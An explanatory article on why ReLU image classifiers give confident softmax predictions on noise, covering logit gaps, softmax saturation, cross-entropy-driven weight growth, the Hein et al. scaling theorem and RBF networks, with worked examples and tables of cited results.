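# Why ReLU Networks Give Confident Predictions on Noise, and What Softmax Contributes

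## What does it mean for a classifier to be overconfident about noise?

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for every class. A network is overconfident about noise if it tends to give one class a high probability when the picture is only static and belongs to none of them. For example, the network in 3Blue1Brown's online math lesson *Analyzing our neural network* labels about 96% of new handwritten digits correctly, but it also confidently labels an image of random pixels as a 5.

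That network has only two hidden layers of 16 units each, but researchers have reported the same behavior in full-sized classifiers since at least 2014. It matters most where a low probability ought to trigger a second check, because a confident wrong answer won't trigger one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the examples of a self-driving car that could fall back on other sensors and a diagnosis system that could call in a doctor.

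### From pixels to a confidence

Digit classifiers are usually trained on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, so the network receives a list of 784 numbers. An image of static the same size is also a list of 784 numbers, and the network applies the same arithmetic to it.

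The first layer computes many weighted sums of the pixels and adds a constant to each. It then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer does the same to the results. Each layer turns the previous layer's outputs g into max(0, Wg + b), and training sets the weights W and the constants b. A ReLU network uses this function, or a close variant, between its layers. Hein and colleagues' definition also includes convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across patches of the image, and several other common parts. Their definition covers almost all standard image classifiers of the time.

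The last layer has no ReLU, so its ten outputs, one per digit, can be positive or negative and of any size. These outputs are called logits. Softmax then converts them into ten positive numbers that add up to 1, with larger numbers for larger logits. The largest number is the confidence, and the digit it belongs to is the prediction. If the logit for 5 is 6 and the other nine are 0, the confidence is about 0.98. If all ten logits are equal, every digit gets 0.1.

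### No answer for "none of these"

A digit classifier's ten shares add up to 1, so its confidence cannot fall below 0.1. The network has no output for declining to name a digit, as a person could when looking at static. Training also gave no reward for low confidence, because every training image was a labeled digit and a higher probability on that label was rewarded.

The features a network learns also contribute to overconfidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. Training never required it to learn features that separate both animals from everything else, so it may classify an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

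The airplane is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input for that classifier, meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. For a digit classifier, static and a photograph of a shoe are both OOD inputs.

The ideal output on static is usually considered to be an even spread, such as 0.1 for each of ten digits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, prefer a nearly even output on degenerate inputs, which they assign to a "rubbish class". Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, derive the same ideal from probability theory. They treat the right answer as a mixture of two cases. If the input comes from the task, the classifier's own probabilities apply. If it comes from elsewhere, it has no relation to the classes, so each class gets an equal share. For example, if an image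 has a 99% chance of being static and the classifier labels it a 5 with full certainty, the mixture gives 5 a probability of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11.

The even spread is a workaround for a network with only ten outputs. An eleventh output for "none of these" seems more natural, and Goodfellow and colleagues call it the traditional approach. But the network then has to be trained on examples of "none of these", and the choice of examples matters a great deal. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The extra output worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice.

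When a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its predictions on real digits, about nine in ten of those predictions should be right, and the classifier is overconfident if fewer are. Static has no right label, so overconfidence on static means a confidence well above what an even spread across the classes would give. How far above is a matter of choice. Goodfellow and colleagues counted any probability over 0.5 as an error, while Hein and colleagues, in one of their tests, called only predictions with confidence above 0.95 overconfident.

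### Two kinds of uncertainty

Low confidence can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be removed with more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. The coin flip is aleatoric because nobody can say how a fair coin will land, even after studying the coin. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because they can look the word up in a dictionary.

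Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give examples of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for digit classifiers. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, because the two classes overlap there. A picture of clothing should produce epistemic uncertainty, because nothing in the training data shows how to handle it. Static should also produce epistemic uncertainty, for the same reason. The distinction is not firm, because a new measurement, such as the order of the pen strokes, might separate the 1s from the 7s. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this point about extra measurements, and adds that someone who knew the exact probability of each class for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several classes remained possible.

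Softmax can express the first kind of uncertainty well. Training on ambiguous scrawls pushes the network's output towards roughly 0.5 for 1 and 0.5 for 7, which is the correct answer. But the confidence is a single number, so we can't tell from it why it is low. Li and colleagues found this problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which many pictures show several objects and could reasonably have several labels. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated these familiar pictures from OOD ones only a little better than chance.

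A good measure of epistemic uncertainty may not solve the problem of overconfidence about static. There is no conclusive proof that it would, and there are reasons to expect that it wouldn't.

(Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and in the first person. It should read: "Nobody has shown that it would, and there are reasons to expect otherwise.")

Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited training digits, uncertainty about the network's weights would vanish, yet static would be as foreign to the task as before. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) prove the related result that the best possible score for detecting OOD inputs compares how likely an input is under the training and OOD distributions, and does not depend on how well the classifier predicts labels. When they ranked fourteen methods on small photographs, the ranking by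 OOD detection was almost unrelated to the ranking by how well each method located the classifier's avoidable errors.

### Three kinds of input

Experiments on "noise" use at least three kinds of input.

Researchers generate random noise with a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on the network. Goodfellow and colleagues drew every pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which puts about two thirds of the values outside the 0-to-1 range of a real image. Hein and colleagues kept their pixel values within that range. Half of their noise images had random pixels, and half were training images with the pixels shuffled. They then blurred all the images and stretched the contrast to restore what the blurring had removed.

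Optimised noise is noise whose pixels have been altered by a search to raise the classifier's confidence. Hein and colleagues took 200 search steps from each noise image, keeping every pixel within 0.3 of its starting value, and the results still looked nothing like digits. The "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) include evolved static, which is also optimised noise.

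A scaled input is an input multiplied by a number above 1. Multiplying by 1.5 turns a pixel of 0.8 into 1.2, which is brighter than any valid pixel. Hein and colleagues multiplied random images by increasing factors until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed for their digit classifier was 1.5.

A result for one kind of noise is weak evidence about the others, because the tests establish different things. Sampling random noise shows the typical confidence for one way of generating it, while a search that optimises noise for high confidence can show that a bad case exists, however rare. On the digit classifier of Hein and colleagues, the average confidence was 0.463 on random noise and 1.000 on optimised noise. They also trained a classifier for photographed house numbers to give even outputs on random noise. Its average confidence on fresh random noise was 0.100,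 the value for even outputs across ten classes, but on optimised noise it was still 0.946. If random noise already gets high confidence, though, a search that starts from it can only do as well or better.

Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 1 as an input is scaled up along almost any direction, but the proof needs inputs of unlimited size, and they note that it does not directly apply to images with pixels between 0 and 1. They use "far from the training data" for these scaled inputs, while Pearce and colleagues use it for unfamiliar pictures with ordinary pixel values. Two papers can therefore seem to contradict each other when they are describing different kinds of input.

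### Measuring confidence and separation

Suppose a classifier receives twenty images of digits and five images of noise. It assigns nineteen of the digits confidences between 0.95 and 0.99, and one smudged digit 0.60. It assigns the noise images 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.55.

The mean maximum confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a set of inputs. The MMC is 0.73 for the noise, far above the ideal of 0.1.

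AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen digit gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image. Here the digit has the higher confidence in 96 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The false positive rate (FPR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR) is the share of noise images that a threshold accepts when it is set to accept 95% of the digits. Here, a threshold of 0.95 accepts nineteen of the twenty digits and none of the noise images.

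Now raise the first noise image from 0.85 to 0.999, above every digit:

| Measure | Original noise | One image raised |
|---|---|---|
| MMC of the noise | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 0 | 0.20 |

The average hardly moves, while AUROC and the FPR get much worse. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) shows that these two measures reflect how much the two sets of scores overlap, but not how wide the gap between them is. The paper also warns that studies disagree about which inputs count as "positive". Hein and colleagues treat the familiar images as positive, as in the example. Other papers treat the OOD inputs as positive, which leaves AUROC unchanged but turns the FPR into a different quantity.

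A classifier can thus be far too confident about noise and still separate it easily from real data. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier had an MMC of 0.463 on random noise, more than four times the ideal, but its MMC on real digits was 0.991, so the AUROC was 0.998 and the FPR at 95% TPR was 0.000. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports a more extreme case in a digit network that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Its average confidence on uniform noise was 83%, yet the AUROC was still 99%. It would be badly misleading to read that 83% as the chance that the image showed the predicted digit, but a suitable confidence cut-off would have caught nearly all of the noise.

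High confidence on noise is not always so harmless. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the classifier of Hein and colleagues gave random noise an MMC of 0.825, almost the same figure. But the AUROC was only 0.827, and a threshold that accepted 95% of the photographs also accepted 82% of the noise, because many photographs got no more confidence than the noise did. Even on digits, optimised noise nearly always got more confidence than a real digit. The AUROC fell to 0.031, and the threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted all of the noise.

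## How does softmax turn large logits into near-certainty?

Softmax raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The classifier in the earlier example has a logit of 6 for the digit 5 and 0 for each of the other nine digits. Since e⁶ is about 403 and e⁰ is 1, softmax gives the 5 a probability of 403/(403 + 9), or about 0.98. This probability depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to all ten logits multiplies every term by e¹⁰⁰, which cancels, so logits of 106 and 100 give the same probabilities as 6 and 0.

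A logit gap is the highest logit minus the logit of another class. Dividing the formula through by its largest term turns the confidence into 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over all the other classes). If one logit exceeds nine equal others by g, the confidence is 1 / (1 + 9e^(−g)):

| Gap g | Confidence p | Slope p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |
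| 20 | 0.99999998 | 0.00000002 |

A logit gap of 2 more than quadruples the top class's share. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe softmax as a smooth version of a function that outputs 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest, which they say is why OOD inputs seldom get evenly spread probabilities.

Confidence also depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a largest logit that exceeds each of the others by 5 gives a confidence of only 0.13, while a gap of 10 gives 0.96. A second logit close to the largest also limits confidence. If two logits are 20 and the other eight are 0, the two classes with the larger logits get 0.5 each.

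### Saturation

The last column of the table is the rate at which confidence rises as the gap grows. If r = 9e^(−g), then p = 1/(1 + r) and 1 − p = r/(1 + r). The derivative of r with respect to g is −r, so the derivative of p is r/(1 + r)², which equals p(1 − p). This rate peaks at 0.25, where p is one half, and approaches zero as p approaches 1.

This flat stretch is called softmax saturation. Widening the gap from 2 to 5 raises confidence by 0.49, but widening it from 10 to 20 adds only 0.0004. Two inputs with very different logits can therefore get almost the same confidence.

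*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The network labeled the first correctly with a confidence of 1.0. It mislabeled the second, ranking the true class 27th, but still had a confidence of 0.998. The logits differed much more than the confidences did. The logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which nearly equals the top logit when one class dominates, was 32.49 for the first photograph and 14.08 for the second.

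Two hand-picked photographs are weak evidence, but the paper also tests whether the extra information is useful in conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. A good set is small for an easy picture and larger for a hard one. Akhavan Attar and colleagues adjusted a standard method using the logarithm of the summed exponentials. With a 95% guarantee, the average set on CIFAR-100 shrank from 8.17 labels to 6.18. With a 90% guarantee, it stayed at 3.13. So the logits held useful information that the standard method did not use, though it helped only at the stricter settings.

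Softmax can output a confidence of exactly 1 because computers store numbers with limited precision. A standard softmax first subtracts the top logit from every logit, so the top class contributes e⁰ = 1 to the total. If the other classes contribute too little, the total rounds to 1 and the confidence is exactly 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) defines the margin as the top logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. It finds that the rounding starts at a margin of about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. With nine equal rivals, the margin is g − ln 9, or about g − 2.2, so the rounding starts at gaps of about 7.7, 18.8 and 38.9.

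Even when the largest probability is close to 1, the small probabilities preserve the gaps between logits, because the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Barron and colleagues note that in 32-bit arithmetic the other classes' probabilities stay accurate up to a logit margin of about 88. The full list of probabilities therefore loses only the common level of the logits, which softmax cancels. Most of the information loss comes from keeping only the largest probability.

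### Feature norm and temperature

The logits come from the last layer, which receives a vector of activations h, called the features. Each class i has its own weight vector w_i and a constant b_i, called the bias. Its logit is

z_i = ‖w_i‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_i + b_i

where the double bars denote length and θ_i is the angle between w_i and h. The length of h is the feature norm. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative beyond that.

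Pearce and colleagues measured the last layers of trained networks, from small digit classifiers to an ImageNet model with 1,000 classes. The biases tended to be small and the weight vectors had similar lengths. The vectors pointed away from each other about evenly, with a cosine near −1/(K − 1) between any two, where K is the number of classes. Vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, were somewhat closer together.

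Suppose that layout has ten classes, weight vectors of length 1 and zero biases, and that h points exactly along the weight vector for 5. The logit for 5 is then the feature norm ‖h‖, the other nine are −‖h‖/9, and the gap is 10/9 of the feature norm. A feature norm of 4.5 gives a gap of 5 and a confidence of 0.94. Doubling the norm to 9 without changing the direction of h gives a gap of 10 and a confidence of 0.9996. A large feature norm gives high confidence only if the direction of h favors one class. If h pointed midway between the vectors for 5 and 3, those two logits would be equal at any feature norm, and the confidence could never exceed 0.5.

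The feature norm rescales the logits, as temperature scaling does. This common method for adjusting confidence divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, a gap of 10 becomes 5 and the confidence drops from 0.9996 to 0.94. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the predicted class doesn't either. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* as a correction for overconfidence on familiar images, a different task from lowering confidence on noise. They chose T using labeled images held back from training.

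*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that softmax probabilities become steadily more spread out as the temperature T rises. They approach equality at very high temperatures, while the top class's probability approaches 1 as T nears zero. Softmax applies temperature by multiplying the logits by β = 1/T. If the biases are zero, the feature norm multiplies the logits in exactly the same way, so a large norm sharpens the probabilities for an unfamiliar input just as a low temperature does for a familiar one. However, temperature scaling uses one T for every input, whereas each input has its own feature norm.

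Researchers also use the size of the features directly as a signal of confidence. *FedLAS* (2026) measures size by summing the absolute activations instead of taking the vector's length, and treats the sum as an indicator of confidence that doesn't depend on which class scores highest.

### Why training enlarges the gaps

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In the ten-class example, the loss is 0.059 when the correct class's logit leads by 5 and 0.0004 when it leads by 10. In exact arithmetic, the probability never reaches 1, so the loss never reaches zero. Once the network labels an image correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by making the logits larger. Guo and colleagues suggested this as a reason larger networks, which can fit nearly all their training images, tend to be more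 overconfident.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* how the weights grow in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. They assume that the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights labels every training example correctly. From any finite weights, a small step in the direction of those separating weights improves every example's gap and lowers the loss, so no finite weights can minimise it. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, drives the loss towards zero, and the weights grow without limit.

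The gap g grows slowly during training because the slope of the loss shrinks roughly like e^(−g) as g increases. As a result, g grows roughly like the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of that time widens the gap by about the same amount. Soudry and colleagues prove this logarithmic growth for two classes, and for almost all separable datasets with more than two.

The theorem also covers the last layer of a deep network if the features feeding it have stopped changing and are separable. Whole networks don't meet that condition during ordinary training, so Soudry and colleagues also trained one on CIFAR-10, without any penalty on large weights. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and validation images are ones kept out of training:

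| Epoch | Norm of last layer's weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network classified new images more accurately even as its loss on them more than doubled. Larger weights also widen the gaps between logits on images the network gets wrong, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

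In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles. Once a network got every training example right, its weight updates aligned strongly with a direction that scales up the logits without changing the predictions. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026), raising the weight norm by 15% made networks take 3.4 times as long to generalize. Raising the temperature while keeping the larger weights removed the whole delay, which suggests that the weight norm caused it by changing the scale of the logits.

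The loss function also affects how large the logits get. Squared error gives each output a finite target, such as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so overshooting the target increases the loss. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compared squared error with cross-entropy in networks trained by predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation. The average length of the logit vector was 11.5 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with squared error.

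Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and can stop the margin from growing. Barron and colleagues calculated where the margin stops growing for Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and checked the result on a small network learning modular addition. With Adam's default settings and a softmax that avoids the rounding problem, the margin levels off at about 18.4. This gives a confidence of about 0.99999999, so softmax still saturates even though the margin stops growing. Without weight decay, the margin kept rising.

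Logits also grow for inputs outside the training data. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports this for a network trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay. The average length of its logit vectors increased during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which it never trained on. One would expect this if the weights grow, since every input passes through them.

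*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a 56-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. The median gap between the top two logits was 14.4, and a tenth of the images had gaps of 21.0 or more. A gap of 21.0 gives a margin of at least 18.8, even if the other nine logits all tie for second place. A standard softmax in 32-bit arithmetic would therefore give at least a tenth of the images a confidence of exactly 1.

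The median confidence was lower for their CIFAR-100 classifier, at 0.994. It was 0.9996 for a stronger 200-class network pretrained on ImageNet. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that model quality, not the number of classes, determines overconfidence, though three networks are weak evidence for that.

These were all familiar images, so high confidence on them is not a mistake in itself. But an unfamiliar image could have a much smaller logit gap and still get high confidence. A noise image with a gap of 7.2, half the CIFAR-10 median, would get a confidence of at least 0.993.

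### Is softmax to blame?

Several researchers have argued that softmax hides information about unusual inputs that the logits contain. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) concludes that logits, unlike softmax probabilities, help to detect ordinary errors, OOD inputs and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. Its evidence is that a second network, given the first network's logits, predicted whether the first network was right far better than softmax confidence did. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) attributes the loss of information to limited decimal precision, which prevents further increases in the largest logit from changing the softmax output.

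The criticism is fair when applied to the single confidence number. But the second network had an extra advantage because it trained on examples of the mistakes it was meant to detect. Its success shows that the logits contain a warning sign, but not that softmax caused the high confidence.

Softmax gives equal logits equal probabilities, so a confident prediction requires a gap between them. A confidence of p requires the top logit to exceed the log-sum-exp of the others by a margin of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 4.6 for a confidence of 0.99 on static. If the other nine classes have equal logits, the top logit must exceed each of them by about 6.8. The layers before softmax must produce this gap. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which some classifiers use to score each class separately, has the same slope, p(1 − p), and saturates in the same way.

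Wei and colleagues give an example in which softmax stays the same and only the training differs. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy gave a confidence of 1.0 to both a CIFAR-10 image and an OOD image. When they trained the same kind of network with the length of the logit vector held constant in the loss, the confidence was 0.66 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.14 for the OOD image. This is only one pair of images, but it shows that softmax can output a nearly even spread on an OOD input if the logits are close together.

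Softmax is indirectly responsible for some of the network's confidence on noise. Combined with cross-entropy, it rewards ever larger logits during training, which can turn a modest gap between logits on noise into a large one. But multiplying equal logits by any number leaves them equal, so this growth cannot explain why the network favors one class on noise in the first place.

Pearce and colleagues found that, for unfamiliar pictures with ordinary pixel values, the main problem also arises before softmax. Features that overlapped with those of the training images caused more of the failures than features far outside their range. When the overlap is complete, the last layer receives the same numbers for an unfamiliar picture as for a familiar one, so no replacement for softmax could tell them apart.

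## Why does a ReLU network grow certain as its input is scaled up?

Doubling every pixel value doubles every weighted sum of the pixels, so a linear classifier without biases doubles all its logits and the gaps between them. Goodfellow and colleagues explain confidence on rubbish inputs this way. Linear models give more extreme predictions far from the training data than near it, and longer input vectors give more confidence. They argue that common deep networks, though not linear, come close because nearly linear parts make training easier. Even people who use sigmoids tune their networks to stay mostly in the sigmoid's nearly linear middle range.

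As an illustration, they added a fixed pattern at increasing strength to one MNIST image of a 4 and plotted the ten logits. Their network used maxout units, which are related to ReLUs and output the largest of several linear functions. The plotted logits were visibly piecewise linear. Wrong predictions stayed the same over wide ranges of pattern strength, and predictions became very extreme once the pattern had turned the image into rubbish.

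Linearity can also produce a large logit from small pixel changes. If each of n pixels changes by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the weighted sum rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and changes of 0.1, the sum rises by 3.9. Independent random changes add nothing on average, which helps explain why optimised noise produces much more confident predictions than random noise.

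This is not a proof for deep networks, which can bend many times between the training data and a distant input. Hein and colleagues' proof covers inputs beyond the last bend, where the network is affine.

### One affine function per region

Call a ReLU on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which ReLUs are on, the rest is multiplication and addition, and the whole network collapses into a single affine function:

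f(x) = Vx + a

Here f(x) is the list of K logits, V is a matrix with one row per class and one column per input value, and a is a list of K constants. For a network with one hidden layer, let S be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then

f(x) = W₂S(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

so V = W₂SW₁ and a = W₂Sb₁ + b₂. Each further layer adds another pair of factors to V.

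The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a linear region. Each hidden unit's state confines these inputs to one side of a flat boundary, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces, one per unit. The region is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so it has finitely many regions.

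The same construction covers convolutional layers, average and max pooling, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to a later layer's output. It also covers the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

A very small network shows the regions at work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden ReLUs, and its output layer copies their values. The logits for its two classes are max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), so the linear regions are the four quarters of the plane. The table gives the network's confidence when four different inputs are multiplied by 1, 10 and 20:

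| Input | Rows of V | × 1 | × 10 | × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.62 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |
| (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 0.73 | 0.99995 | 0.999999998 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −0.5) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For (1, 0.5), the logit gap is 0.5 at the original size, 5 when the input is multiplied by 10, and 10 when it is multiplied by 20. The network never becomes more confident on the last two inputs, for different reasons explained in the proof.

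### Why confidence tends to 1

The proof starts with a lemma about rays. As the factor α grows, the scaled input αx moves away from the origin along a ray.

**Lemma 3.1.** For every input x, there is a factor beyond which αx stays in one linear region forever.

Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The ray therefore can't leave a region and come back to it, and each region the ray enters covers a single unbroken stretch of it. Since there are finitely many regions, there are finitely many stretches, and the last one has no end.

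**Theorem 3.1.** Suppose that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x, the confidence at αx tends to 1 as α grows.

"Almost every" means that the exceptions take up no volume in the input space. The proof has four steps:

1. By the lemma, once α is large enough, the logits are αVx + a, with V and a fixed.
2. Write v_i for row i of V. The logit of class i is then α(v_i · x) + a_i. Let k be the class with the largest v_i · x. Two classes i and j can tie only if (v_i − v_j) · x = 0. Because the rows differ, this equation describes a flat sheet through the input space, which has no volume.
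3. The gap between class k and any other class j is α(v_k − v_j) · x + a_k − a_j. The number multiplying α is positive, so the gap grows along a straight line, and the constants a_k and a_j matter less and less.
4. The confidence is 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the other classes). Every gap grows without limit, so the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

The ReLU layers make the gaps between the top logit and the others grow linearly with the input scale α, and softmax turns that linear growth into an exponentially fast approach to certainty. If the slowest-growing gap increases by s per unit of α, then adding 1/s to α divides the distance between the top probability and 1 by about e or more.

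Hein and colleagues point out that temperature scaling cannot prevent this. Dividing the logits by T makes the gaps between them grow T times more slowly, but they still grow. With T = 2, the input (1, 0.5) in the small network reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at a scaling factor of 40 instead of 20.

The theorem describes only the limit, and confidence can fall as the input is scaled up. Take a network with one input x and the logits max(0, x) and 2 max(0, x − 3). At x = 1 it favors the first class with a confidence of 0.73, which rises to 0.95 at x = 3. The second hidden unit then switches on. At x = 6 the classes tie, and by x = 20 the network favors the second class with a confidence of 0.999999. So the class that wins in the limit may differ from the class the network predicts for the original input.

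### The condition on V

The input (1, 1) in the small network is one of the rare exceptions that "almost every" allows for. Its two logits are tied at every scale, but even a tiny change to the input breaks the tie, and scaling up the changed input then drives the confidence to 1.

For the input (−1, −0.5), however, both hidden units are off, so both rows of V are zero and scaling the input doesn't change the logits. Nudging the input doesn't change this, because the same holds across a whole quarter of the plane.

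More generally, if two classes have identical rows, the gap between their logits is a_k − a_j at every scale. If those two classes lead the others, their constants determine how they split the probability, and the confidence approaches a limit below 1. Identical rows for two losing classes don't prevent the confidence from approaching 1, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary.

Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking it unless the network's output is constant. A violation would affect only the rays that end in the region where it occurs. This is their judgment rather than a measured result, but it is reasonable for large networks, because two rows with thousands of entries each are unlikely to match exactly unless an entire layer switches off. The small network breaks the condition easily because its only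 layer has two units.

### A network that loses confidence with distance

Nothing about softmax forces confidence to rise far from the training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from distances to stored points. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyze, the stored points are the N training inputs x_l, and the logit of class k is

f_k(x) = Σ_l c_kl e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

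The c_kl are learned weights, and γ sets how quickly a training point's influence fades with distance. Far from all the training points, every term is nearly zero, so the logits are nearly equal.

Theorem 3.2 gives the distance at which this happens. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest of these totals. Every class's probability lies within ε of 1/K whenever

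r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

The proof is short. Each exponential in the sum is at most e^(−γr²), so any two logits differ by at most Ae^(−γr²). The condition on r makes this difference at most ln(1 + Kε), which puts every softmax probability within ε of 1/K.

For ten classes with γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.6. Beyond it, every class gets a probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Making the weights 10,000 times larger increases the distance only to about 4.0. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the gaps grow without limit, and larger weights in the last layer make them grow faster.

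Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow RBF network on MNIST digits altered to fool it. It got 55.4% of them wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test digits. It also gave no confident answers on Gaussian noise. RBF units respond only near particular points, though, so they generalize poorly to new images. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with RBF and similar units, but those that resisted altered images had high error even on their training data. Hein and colleagues considered getting a guarantee like Theorem 3.2 for neural networks a very important open problem. Later work has tried Bayesian and distance-based output layers.

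### Scaling real classifiers

The theorem does not show how large α must be. Hein and colleagues measured the scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence on images of uniform random pixels, testing four ordinary classifiers and taking the median over 10,000 trials. They also clipped the scaled images to the valid range, setting values above 1 to 1, and counted how many still had confidence above 95%.

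| Training data | Median factor | Clipped images above 95% confidence | Values clipped to 1 at the median factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 33% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 90% |

The last column follows from the median factor: multiplying by α pushes every value above 1/α past the limit.

Scaling up the input always produced high confidence eventually, as the theorem predicts, even in networks trained on noise. Training on noise did raise the scaling factor needed for three of the four datasets. The factors varied widely. The digit classifier needed inputs only slightly brighter than valid ones, while the house-number classifier typically needed a mid-gray pixel of 0.5 to be scaled to about 14.

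The clipped images are more surprising because they are valid images and nearly all of them got high confidence. But at the median factor for CIFAR-10, 88% of the color values are at their maximum, so the image is mostly white with scattered darker or colored specks, unlike ordinary static. The factor for each image also came from a search that used the network, so the result doesn't measure confidence on random noise.

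### Bounded and unbounded inputs

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not by itself explain high confidence on ordinary noise images. An image that contains a fully white pixel can't be scaled up without leaving the valid range. Even the longest valid 28-by-28 image, which is all white, has a length of only 28 as a vector, compared with about 16 for an image of uniform static. A ray may therefore leave the valid range before it reaches its last linear region.

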